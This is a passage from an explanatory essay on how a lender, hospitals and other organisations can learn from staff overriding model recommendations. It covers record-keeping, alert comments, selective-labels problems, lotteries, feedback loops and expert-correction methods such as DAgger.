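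The lender can avoid much of this problem by waiting to see who repays. The outcomes of the 140 loans B approved are correct labels, whatever B believed, so even the bad approvals add accurate training data, though they lose money. The lender learns nothing this way about the 860 people B refused.

### What to record

| Entry | Example for the nurse | Why the lender needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
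| Recommendation and score | Refuse, 41 | To know whether the decision was an override |
| Model version | March version | A later version may already have fixed the fault |
| Reviewer's first view | Approve | To separate the officer's judgement from the model's influence |
| Final decision | Approve | To know what happened to the applicant |
| Reason | Credit history missing, but she has had a card for eleven years | To find the cause |
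| Later outcome | No missed payments after a year | To check who was right |

Officers should fill in everything except the outcome when they make the decision, because someone who reconstructs a reason a year later will know how the loan turned out. Asking for a first view in every case may reduce accuracy somewhat, as the experiment with veterinary radiologists suggested, but the lender can instead ask for one in a random sample of files.

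The final decision needs its own entry in the record because a user's click on an alert may not reflect it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 1,243 alerts that urged primary-care doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of them. The reasons they chose most often were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient, all of which postpone a decision. Some typed "done", or "Not PCP" to say that they weren't the patient's primary-care physician. Yet doctors who saw the alerts placed orders in line with the recommendations more often than doctors who didn't (49.9 against 34.6 per cent). Acceptance could be misleading too, since in four cases a doctor seems to have ordered a drug through the alert by mistake.

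People often give poor reasons for overriding software, even when it prompts them for one. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7 per cent of them, and for another 43.3 per cent they selected "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the alert was overridden. They typed a comment for fewer than one in 200, and 68 per cent of those comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC". A lender would do better to ask staff for one fact from the applicant's file, which is harder to fake and gives an investigator somewhere to start.

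### Finding faults through comments

Hospitals provide the most detailed evidence about overrides because their software shows clinicians many alerts. Most of these follow rules that people wrote, such as a warning when a patient on a certain heart drug has low potassium. Staff who find a faulty rule can rewrite it. Nobody can rewrite a learned credit model this way, so the hospital evidence is more useful to a lender for finding problems than for repairing them.

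At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student researcher noticed that some comments on overridden alerts sounded angry. The group kept the comments for audit, and they didn't normally reach the people who maintained the alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then studied the comments systematically in *Cranky comments* (2019). Of 282 rules that had produced an alert in just under two years, 120 had at least ten comments. For each of those 120, one researcher read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and checked them against patients' records and the rule's logic. A second researcher assessed the findings, and the two discussed any disagreements.

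They found that 62 of the 282 rules were broken and another 13 needed improvement, together 26.6 per cent. The true share could be higher, because they didn't examine the 162 rules with few or no comments. A rule counted as broken if even one alert contradicted its stated logic, so the figure doesn't measure the share of alerts that were wrong.

Some of the faults resemble the one that harmed the nurse. The low-potassium warning appeared when the laboratory entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number, because the software treated the word as a missing or low result. Correcting this cut the warnings from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule prompted doctors to prescribe a beta blocker to patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed it under a slightly different class. One doctor responded "He is on beta blocker!" and another "you are stupid".

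Aaron and colleagues also tested ways of deciding which rules to investigate first. Ranking rules by how often their alerts drew a comment was worse than chance, with eight faulty rules in the top 20 when a random 20 would include about 12. Ranking them by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested annoyance put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A trained text classifier put 17 there but took much more work to set up. Partners settled on a daily email to the people who maintain the alerts, containing every comment from the previous 24 hours, with those that suggested annoyance highlighted.

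A larger volume of comments may be too much for anyone to read. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) report in *Why do users override alerts?* that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee left 85,886 comments in a year, an average of 239 per alert. The researchers took 3,919 comments on eight alerts and had two physicians and the language model GPT-4 summarise them separately. Five experts then rated the summaries without knowing their source. They rated GPT-4's summaries higher for completeness (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the physicians' summaries) and about the same for clarity, accuracy and usefulness.

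Newer models would probably do better, but replacing the comments with a summary is still risky. Any decent summary will include a complaint made by 200 people but may leave out a dangerous fault that only one person reported. The lender could use a model to group the comments by topic and pass on any that describe wrong data, however few there are.

Comments also can't reveal an alert that never appeared. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that faults often last a long time and that alerts which fail to appear are particularly hard to detect. The lender has the same problem if its officers see only the files the model recommends refusing, because they will never override a mistaken approval.

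### When overrides suddenly rise

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, started with the pattern of overrides across its alerts rather than the comments. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt a clinician's work, using data from January to June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

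Eight of the eleven had a steady override rate, averaging 95 per cent. A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff considered why. The most frequent alert told doctors that nobody had verified a new patient's list of home medications, and they overrode it 99 per cent of the time. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the list before the pharmacist finished checking it. Other alerts existed to satisfy regulators. An override rate near 100 per cent therefore didn't mean that the medical advice was wrong, and retraining a model to give different advice would not have fixed the problem.

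The other three had risen sharply. One warned that a patient with an infection wasn't under the right isolation precautions, and its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. Users explained in interviews that around that time Mayo had begun requiring masks only around high-risk patients, instead of for everyone.

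The end of universal masking was only part of the explanation. Al Wahsh and colleagues used their data to locate the problem, but they needed interviews to explain it. Infection-control staff had designed the alert for their own surveillance, and Mayo had later extended it to bedside nurses. Nurses at the affected site, many of them new, felt that isolation compliance wasn't their job, and the site's patients were more complex than those elsewhere. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to infection-control staff only, but they don't report how many overrides this prevented.

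To detect such changes, a lender should track monthly overrides for groups of applicants as well as the total. Suppose officers normally override 20 per cent of refusals, or 200 a month. After the address format changes, overrides for the 40 refused applicants who have recently moved rise from 8 to 20. The total rises only from 200 to 212, which is within normal variation because its standard deviation is about 13. Among recent movers the standard deviation is only about 2.5, so a rise of 12 is unlikely to be chance. If the lender watches 50 groups of this size, it should still expect a false alarm or two each year, even if it investigates only rises of more than three standard deviations.

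### From disagreement to repair

Sorting the overrides by cause shows the lender which of them call for a change to the model.

| What the override turns out to be | Hospital example | What the lender would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not a real disagreement | The doctor had already acted | The way it records decisions |
| Wrong data | A laboratory entered a word instead of a number | The data feed |
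| Missing information | A rule ignored that a drug was in eye drops, which need no blood test | The model's inputs |
| Wrong person or moment | Nurses received an alert meant for infection control | Who sees the recommendation, and when |
| A different view of the costs | A doctor accepted higher blood pressure in an elderly patient | The committee's value for c, if the officer is right |
| A reviewer's mistake | A doctor misreads the chart | The reviewer's training or authority |

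Someone other than the officer should judge whether the officer or the model was right. The lender could give the original documents to two experienced colleagues and hide both the score and the officer's decision. They should also judge some files on which the officer and the model agreed, since reviewing only disagreements would miss the mistakes that both made. Reviewing thirty overrides and thirty agreements a month would take 40 hours if each colleague spent 20 minutes on every file. Once the loans have had time to succeed or fail, the lender can also check the colleagues' judgments against the outcomes.

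The repair should address the cause. If the lender retrained the model on overrides like the nurse's but left the data feed broken, the model might learn that a missing credit history is harmless. It would then misjudge applicants who really have none. Mayo's researchers also concluded that each alert still needs an owner after it is introduced. At the lender, a named person should have the authority to get the feed fixed, so that the officer's note isn't ignored the way Sandra Palmen's memo was at the Dutch tax authority.

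The lender should then test the repaired system on cases that played no part in the repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* warns that an update meant to improve a model can introduce new errors, which an overall accuracy figure may hide. For example, a new credit model might make 180 mistakes instead of 200 by correcting 50 old ones and introducing 30 others. Officers who have learned where the old model fails will look in the wrong places for those 30. In medicine, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) likewise say that updates are necessary when training data go stale but also create new risks.

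The retrained model also needs separate tests for each group. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), which studied models whose past outputs influence their future training data, found that retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. The lender's model could therefore improve on average while making worse decisions for people who have recently moved.

Finally, the lender should tell officers what it changed and why, and whether their overrides turned out to be right. Tutors in the study of oversight screens complained that they couldn't see whether their corrections had any effect. Such feedback may not make officers trust the model more, however. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people photographs on which a simulated system had marked human faces. Some participants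 could correct the marks and believed the system would learn from their corrections. They trusted the system less than the others did and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

The participants were online workers who spent about 14 minutes on the task, so loan officers may react differently. Less trust could also be useful where officers accept too many wrong recommendations. But a lender shouldn't treat officers' impressions as evidence that the new version is better or worse. It should give officers the test results, including the kinds of cases the new version gets wrong.

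### When the model's errors return as labels

Retraining can go wrong even if the lender keeps perfect records. If a reviewer defers to the model for any of the reasons in the previous section, the model's errors go back into the training data with what looks like human approval.

Suppose reviewer A starts accepting the model's recommendation without thought in nine files out of ten, and reviews the rest as accurately as before. A now corrects only 12 of the 200 mistaken refusals, so if the lender uses A's decisions as labels, the other 188 go back to the model marked as correct. A's override accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because A also wrongly approves only 8 of the 800 bad risks, so 12 of A's 20 overrides are correct, which is still 60 per cent.

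*Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues, 2024) simulates a version of this problem. In large physics experiments, people on shift inspect charts for signs that a detector has malfunctioned. The researchers trained an algorithm to do this by rewarding it when it matched a simulated operator's label and penalising it when it didn't. The operator was wrong at random 30 per cent of the time, but the algorithm became more accurate than the operator because random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

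The researchers then let the operator see the algorithm's answer and adopt it with a probability that depended on the algorithm's confidence. The algorithm still surpassed the operator's original accuracy. If the operator had always agreed, however, learning would have stopped, because every answer the algorithm gave would have earned the reward. The algorithm can therefore still learn when the operator sometimes defers to it, at least when the operator's own errors are random. The data were artificial, and Jullian Parra and colleagues expect biases shared by real operators to be the main difficulty in practice. If every loan officer distrusts self-employed applicants, for example, more labels will only reinforce that bias in the model.

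Sometimes a model's error changes the outcome, so waiting for the outcome doesn't expose the error. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. Clinicians switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction looks correct in the hospital's data. After enough updates on such data, a model can end up predicting its own past outputs while its measured performance looks stable or even improves. Running a model silently before launch can't reveal this problem, because nobody acts on its predictions during the trial.

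The researchers simulated yearly updates using about 31,000 intensive-care records, mostly assuming that clinicians always followed the model. The threshold that looked best at launch wrongly flagged 19 per cent of patients who would have survived. A stricter threshold that flagged 9 per cent of these patients looked slightly worse at first but generally produced a better model after a few years.

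They also compared two ways of halving the number of false labels in the data. One model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the survivors, but a random half of those errors were kept out of the data. Another model's stricter threshold reduced the wrong flags to 10 per cent, and all of them entered the data. The model with random corrections stayed considerably more accurate. Random correction removes some of the errors about which the model was confident, whereas a stricter threshold removes only the borderline ones.

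This simulation is some of the better evidence for the feedback claim, because it suggests that people who correct half of a model's errors could protect its training data more than a stricter cut-off would. However, no real people made the corrections. Human reviewers are likely to catch obvious errors and miss plausible ones, so their corrections may protect the data less well than random ones.

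Correct predictions can also distort the data. Suppose a hospital model warns that a patient will deteriorate, and a doctor intervenes and prevents it. The warning then looks like a false alarm, and retraining teaches the model not to warn about similar patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this effect for scores that already influence what people do. At the lender, it could happen if an officer responded to a low score by arranging smaller, affordable monthly payments.

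Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated the size of the problem for CHARTwatch, a warning system at a Toronto hospital. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and their agreement was associated with what they did next. The researchers used these observations to guide simulated retraining. They found that each round would lower the model's score on a standard measure of accuracy by less than two percentage points, but that the losses would add up. Leaving out patients who had an alert and then did well from retraining may reduce these losses. A hospital can identify those patients only if it has recorded the alerts and the outcomes, and clinicians' responses help it estimate how many of them the alerts saved.

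### Learning where experts agree

Some human decisions deserve more weight as labels than others. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) propose training models on experts' decisions in the kinds of cases where experts consistently agree, and on observed outcomes in the rest.

One reason for developing the method was that the outcome a model predicts may not be what the decision-maker needs to know. The model at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but hotline staff want to know whether the child is at risk. A family that needs help may never have a child removed, so a model that learns only from removals may give that family a low score.

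Usually only one expert has handled each case, so nobody can simply count how many agreed. The method works around this in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict what the experts decided from the recorded facts.
2. Select the cases in which it predicts one decision with very high probability, such as 95 per cent.
3. Estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. Drop the case if the prediction depends on one or a few people.
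4. Train the final model, using the experts' decision as the label in the cases that remain and the observed outcome in all others.

The third step checks whether a pattern reflects agreement among many experts or the habits of one. If a single officer handles nearly all applications from farmers and refuses every one, a model can predict those refusals perfectly even though they reflect only that officer's opinion of farmers.

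De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested the method on emergency-room data with simulated experts. On the scale used for the pretrial risk tools, where guessing scores 0.5, a model trained on outcomes alone scored about 0.80 and their combined method about 0.86. The combined method still scored 0.82 when half the experts turned away all women, but it fell to 0.60 when all the experts did so, because it treated their shared prejudice as expertise.

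They then applied it to 46,544 real calls to the Allegheny hotline from 2010 to 2014. Compared with a model trained only on removals, the new model was better at giving high scores to calls that investigators later substantiated or that led to services for the family, and about as good at predicting removals. The researchers found no early sign that it made racial disparities worse, but they don't recommend using it at the hotline without a broader assessment.

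The method assumes that agreement is a sign of correctness, which the data can't establish. The researchers suggest checking whether the method changes how often the model selects people from different groups. A large change can have a good explanation, but in their simulations the largest change by far occurred when every expert shared the prejudice against women.

The method has two other limits for the lender. The calls dated from before the county introduced its model, so the experts couldn't have agreed merely because they had all seen the same score. Loan officers who see the score might, so the lender should apply the method to decisions from before it had a model, or to the first views officers record before seeing the score. The method also uses only decisions that the recorded facts can predict. If an officer approves the nurse because of a phone call, the method will leave that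 approval out, because what the officer learned from the call isn't among those facts. Yet the bail and hotline studies suggested that such information often lets a person improve on the model. The lender can capture it only by asking officers for their reasons and perhaps adding a new field to the application form.

### Evidence from systems in use

Fixing faults that overrides reveal has measurably reduced alerts. Partners halved one alert's volume, and Liu and colleagues report that Clickbusters, a ten-step review programme at Vanderbilt, reduced unnecessary alerts by 15 per cent. Both results are reductions in interruptions, which are easier to measure than benefits to patients. Evidence that retraining a model on overrides improves it in live use is much harder to find.

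*NPO* (Gaikwad and Doke, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that recommends whether to remove faulty equipment from data-centre networks. For each type of situation, the system keeps a score of its confidence in its recommendation. An operator's approval moves the score towards 1 and an override moves it towards 0. If each response closes a tenth of the gap, for example, one override lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.72. An override also triggers retraining under controlled conditions.

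Over 12 months, operators overrode 16 of the system's recommendations, fewer than one in a hundred. Gaikwad and Doke report that the recommendations cut the average repair time for one class of incident by 33 per cent and halved diagnosis time. They don't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of having the system, and 16 corrections seem too few to account for much of the gain. The curves that show the system learning from overrides come from a simulation. Their main measure also counts every override as the system's error, so it would improve if operators simply deferred to the system more often.

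To measure the effect of retraining more directly, the lender could train two new versions of its model on the same loans, adding the lessons from overrides to only one, and compare both on later loans with known outcomes. If the two versions made the same number of mistakes, the overrides would have added nothing to what the model could learn from the repayment records, even if both versions were better than the model they replaced.

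## What a system can still learn when no person decides

Even if overrides improve the lender's model, the lender might have learned the same things without an officer deciding anything. This possibility conflicts with the feedback claim, which is that human disagreement improves a model only while a person remains in the loop.

### Refusals that leave no trace

Suppose the lender lets its software decide all 10,000 applications a month, and it refuses 1,000 and approves 9,000, of whom 450 default. The lender's records then show a 95 per cent repayment rate on the 9,000 loans and no outcome for the 1,000 refusals. Refusing the 200 good customers among them is never recorded as a mistake, because they never had a loan to repay. The only mistakes the lender can see are loans that went bad, so retraining on these records is more likely to make the model refuse more people than fewer.

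*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained only on approved applicants estimates how likely approved applicants are to repay, while the lender wants to know how likely any applicant is to repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that accepted applicants are the ones an earlier model rated safest, so testing a credit model only on them makes it look better than it is.

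More data doesn't help if it all comes from decisions made under too strict a rule. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a new bank that wants at least 70 per cent of its loans repaid. The bank first lends only to people above a certain credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820, and then trains a model on the results. When the starting cut-off was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were essentially useless, however many loans the bank had made. Lower starting cut-offs could produce nearly ideal decisions. But under any fixed cut-off, the bank never learns whether the people it always refuses would have repaid. The researchers also proved that if the first cut-off is too strict and the model changes only in response to errors in its training data, retraining may never correct the cut-off.

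*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which everyone the model accepts turns out well. Each round of retraining then looks like an improvement, and the model's single parameter moves to the highest value allowed.

### Picking applicants and drawing lots

Overrides provide some of the missing outcomes. When reviewer A approves 200 of the 1,000, the lender eventually learns that 120 repaid and 80 didn't. But A picked those 200 because they looked promising, so their 60 per cent repayment rate is a poor guide to the other 800. If the lender assumed that the 800 were similar, it would expect 480 of them to repay, but the true number is 80. If it assumed nothing about them, it could conclude only that between 120 and 920 of the 1,000 would have repaid.

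Now suppose the lender approves 50 of the 1,000 by lottery. About 10 repay, which gives an estimate of 20 per cent, the true figure. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

One month's lottery would therefore usually give an estimate between 9 and 31 per cent. After a year and 600 approvals, the standard error would fall to 1.6 percentage points, without anyone having to judge an applicant.

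The lottery gives a better measure of how often the model is wrong, but A finds more of the people it is wrong about. A's 200 approvals include 120 good customers, compared with about 40 if the lottery approved 200 people.

If a good loan earns $1,000 and a bad one loses $2,000, the 50 lottery loans lose the lender about $70,000 a month. They also leave 40 borrowers in default, some of whom would have been better off if refused. The lender could make the loans small or promise not to pursue the debts, but people may repay such loans at a different rate from ordinary ones.

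*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes data from Kreditech, a German company that gave 1,967 customers small loans without scoring them. These customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those it had accepted in the usual way. Kreditech normally accepted about 69 per cent of applicants. If it would have accepted the same share of the unscored group, the people it would have refused defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the rest. The scores were broadly right, so lending without them cost money.

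A cheaper method is reject inference, in which a lender uses what it knows about accepted applicants to estimate what the refused ones would have done, and adds the estimates to its training data. Kozodoi and colleagues tested this on a sample of randomly approved loans, which few earlier researchers had been able to obtain. Reject inference improved credit models only modestly. Correcting the way the lender evaluated its model helped more, raising profit by about 8 per cent when they used the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept. They still needed the random loans to find out which methods worked.

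### Who can be part of a lottery

The lottery can give applicants different chances of approval. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a lender can learn the best policy as long as every kind of applicant has some chance. The lender could approve one in ten of the refused applicants just below the cut-off and one in fifty of those far below it. Each approval in the first group would count as ten people in the analysis, and each in the second as fifty. Approving fewer applicants from the second group reduces the number of bad loans, but a few repayments in that group can shift the estimate a good deal.

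The lender also has no need to refuse anyone at random, since it already sees what happens to the people it approves. In court, a lottery would have to release some people whom the algorithm would have detained. Those defendants would benefit, but one of them might commit a crime against a stranger. Kilbertus and colleagues consider releasing defendants by coin flip unethical, and say that even limited randomness in criminal justice needs a wider debate. At a child-welfare hotline, the missing outcomes are mostly for families nobody investigated. A lottery there would mean visiting some families with low scores, which is intrusive but doesn't leave a child in danger.

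A lender may also have good commercial reasons to stop the lottery too early. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyses a decision-maker that must learn how often members of a group of similar people succeed, but sees outcomes only for those it accepts. If it values future rewards less than present ones, the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. After enough failures, it stops accepting the group and so learns nothing more about it. If it cares only about its average reward over an endless future, it should always keep some chance of accepting the group's members.

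Because lenders discount the future, a group that would have repaid could have an unlucky start and permanently lose access to credit, even though the lender acted sensibly by its own standards. A regulator might reasonably want the lottery to continue for longer than the lender does.

### Deciders who disagree with one another

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues estimated missing outcomes without anyone having to release defendants at random, because the court had assigned judges to cases more or less at random. A lender could do something similar by randomly dividing its 1,000 recommended refusals between a strict officer and a lenient one.

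| Officer | Files | Approved | Repaid | Possible share of good customers in the pile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 500 | 100 | 60 | 12% to 92% |
| Lenient | 500 | 300 | 80 | 16% to 56% |

Each range in the last column runs from the case where none of the people the officer refused would have repaid to the case where all of them would have. Because the lender split the files at random, both officers' files contain about the same share of good customers, and that share must fall within both ranges. It therefore lies between 16 and 56 per cent, a much narrower range than the strict officer's results alone would give.

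In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) work out when such data can give an exact answer. In this example, their formula divides the difference in repayments by the difference in approvals. The lenient officer approved 200 more people than the strict one and 20 more repaid, so the formula gives 10 per cent. That would be right if the applicants on whom the officers differed were as likely to repay as everyone else with the same recorded facts. Here they are less likely to repay, because the strict officer had already approved many of the best customers, and the true share is 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues consider this condition too strong to rely on, so they also calculate ranges like those in the table and train models to allow for them.

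Chen and colleagues' method needs deciders who differ, but they don't have to be human. The lender could randomly send each application to one of two models with different cut-offs. Software may even make the analysis easier, because it uses only recorded facts. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that when staff override a score for reasons missing from the data, the gap between accepted and refused applicants becomes harder to correct. Their example is a lender that manually rejects people with a court judgment for debt, which the model has no information about.

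Comparing deciders can't show what would have happened to people whom every decider refuses. If two loan officers, or two models, both turn away all farmers, the lender can't learn from their decisions whether farmers would repay. To find out, the lender would have to approve a few farmers on some other basis, such as a lottery.

### Loops that feed on themselves

Selective labels do more harm when the model's decisions also determine where anyone looks next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. In their simplest model, a city has two areas and one police officer:

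1. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in one area and a black ball for each in the other.
2. Each day someone draws a ball, and its colour decides where the officer goes. The ball then goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gets another ball of that colour.

Suppose police patrols find crime on 10 per cent of visits to one area and 11 per cent of visits to another. The patrols should divide almost evenly, but in the long run they go only to the second area, because each crime found there makes another visit more likely and nobody records crimes where there is no patrol. If the two areas have identical crime rates, the final split depends on the starting conditions and on luck.

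The researchers used figures for the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. They calculated that about 57 per cent of patrols should go to the busier area, but their urn simulation ended up sending all patrols there.

In this model, a human officer patrols every day and sees each crime in person. The feedback loop continues anyway, because the records determine where the officer goes. An officer who sometimes followed a hunch would add some information about the neglected area, but so would a random patrol.

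Reports from residents help because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the two areas have crime rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the first should get 25 per cent of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 18 per cent if the system weights reports and police discoveries equally. That is still too low, but much better than the zero it would get from police discoveries alone. The calculation also assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which is doubtful.

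The full repair needs no human judgement. If police spend 90 per cent of their days in one area, the system discards 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and only 10 per cent of those they discover in the other. With equal crime rates of 10 per cent, 100 days of patrols would produce about nine discoveries in the first area and one in the second. The system would keep an average of 0.9 from each, so the two totals would grow equally. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the right split for both the urn model and PredPol, a commercial system then in use in Los Angeles. The repair still needs some patrols in both areas, because an area without patrols would produce no discoveries to reweight.

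### Predictions that come true because people act on them

In some medical feedback loops, monitoring the model's accuracy makes matters worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people near the end of life. A hospital wants to spare patients pointless side effects, so it builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

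A hypothetical example shows why nobody notices the harm. Suppose that of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without it. Before the hospital used the model, it treated everyone, and the groups' survival rates differed by 20 percentage points. Afterwards, the patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, so 20 more of them die and the difference grows to 40 points. Because the difference is larger, the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

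Successful treatment can also make a good model look less accurate, so a hospital that judged models by accuracy might discard it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two kinds of patient, that if the percentages a model predicts are correct both before and after launch, using it has changed no outcomes. Either doctors treated patients as before, or the changes in treatment didn't affect outcomes.

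*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a philosophical analysis, points out that acting on a prediction can prevent learning even when the prediction would have come true anyway. It can also hide improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. If the rule excludes people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, and ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out because none of them receives it.

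van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which doctors or other care-givers can use the model, and researchers compare how their patients fare. This is easier to defend than drawing lots over individual treatment, because every patient still has a doctor choosing their care and nobody yet knows whether the model helps. It tests whether the model does good overall. It doesn't tell the hospital which patients the model misjudged, and a modest effect on survival could take many doctors and a long time to detect.

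*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. The data include these cases because somebody disagreed with the prediction. This evidence has the same weakness as reviewer A's approvals, since doctors probably persist with the patients who seem strongest.

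### Expert answers without final authority

An expert can also correct a model without deciding anything. The clearest evidence comes from robotics and games, where each action affects the situation the next one starts from.

A model that learns to drive by copying an expert is trained only on the situations the expert gets into. A small mistake puts it in an unfamiliar position, where it is more likely to make another. If the model has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step in the expert's own situations, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, Tε is one mistake, while T²ε is 100, or a mistake at every step.

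Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the model learns to copy the expert.
2. The model performs the task itself.
3. The expert labels each situation the model reached with the action the expert would have taken.
4. The model retrains on all the labels so far, and the process returns to step 2.

With enough rounds and data, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T, provided some model of the chosen type can match the expert well in those situations. The total harm from those mistakes grows as slowly only if the expert can also recover quickly from the model's errors.

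Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A model trained on the expert's own laps kept falling off the track even as more laps were added, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. The DAgger model stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. After the first round, the model did the steering and the expert's answers affected only its later training, so the expert improved the model without having the final say over any of its turns.

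In their second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program rather than a person, and it had full access to the game's internal state. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) applies a related idea to language models that write software. A stronger model takes over from a weaker one at a random point in a task, so the corrections begin from situations the weaker model created. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) also mixes a teacher's actions into the learner's attempts. It reports consistent gains over other training methods, and its 4-billion-parameter model outperformed representative software agents twice that size.

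People may still give better feedback when they have authority over the system. *HG-DAgger* (2018) lets a human expert take control whenever they think it necessary and decide when to hand it back. The method assumes that people give better corrections while they are in control than when they label situations afterwards. It also relies on the expert to intervene in dangerous moments, which matters more for a car carrying passengers than for a kart that can fall off a track repeatedly without harm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a trade-off among coverage, safety and the expert's effort when choosing whether to ask for labels, let the robot request help or let a person take over.

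Unlike a single loan decision, managing a loan involves a long sequence of choices. Suppose software decides each month whether to send a struggling borrower a reminder, offer smaller payments or call in the debt. If it learned only from accounts that officers had managed, it would know little about borrowers who stopped responding because its own letters had frightened them. Officers could look at a sample of those accounts and record what they would do next, even if the software kept making the decisions. Training on these records with DAgger would make the software act more like the officers. This is worthwhile only if the officers are good at the job, and it wouldn't show whether their choices led to more repayments.

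Experts can also estimate outcomes that nobody observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who had a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support or another medical event had intervened, so nobody could know whether they would have recovered. Three to five specialists read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

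The estimates showed that models about equally good at ranking patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for patients whose outcomes were unknown, which ordinary testing would have missed. But training a model to agree more closely with the specialists generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes, and Shen and colleagues don't treat the specialists, who may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawal of treatment, as right. The work also required at least 4,287 separate assessments.

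If two officers each labeled 50 refused files, at 20 minutes a file and $40 an hour, the labels would cost the lender about $1,300 a month, compared with about $70,000 for the lottery. But the lottery shows which applicants repaid, while the labels only record which ones the officers think would have repaid.

### Appeals, audits and later outcomes

An appeal brings in information from the person who often knows the most about the case. The nurse could have sent the lender eleven years of credit card statements, which would have exposed the faulty address format as clearly as an officer's phone call. Like residents' reports of crime, appeals can come from places where the system isn't collecting data.

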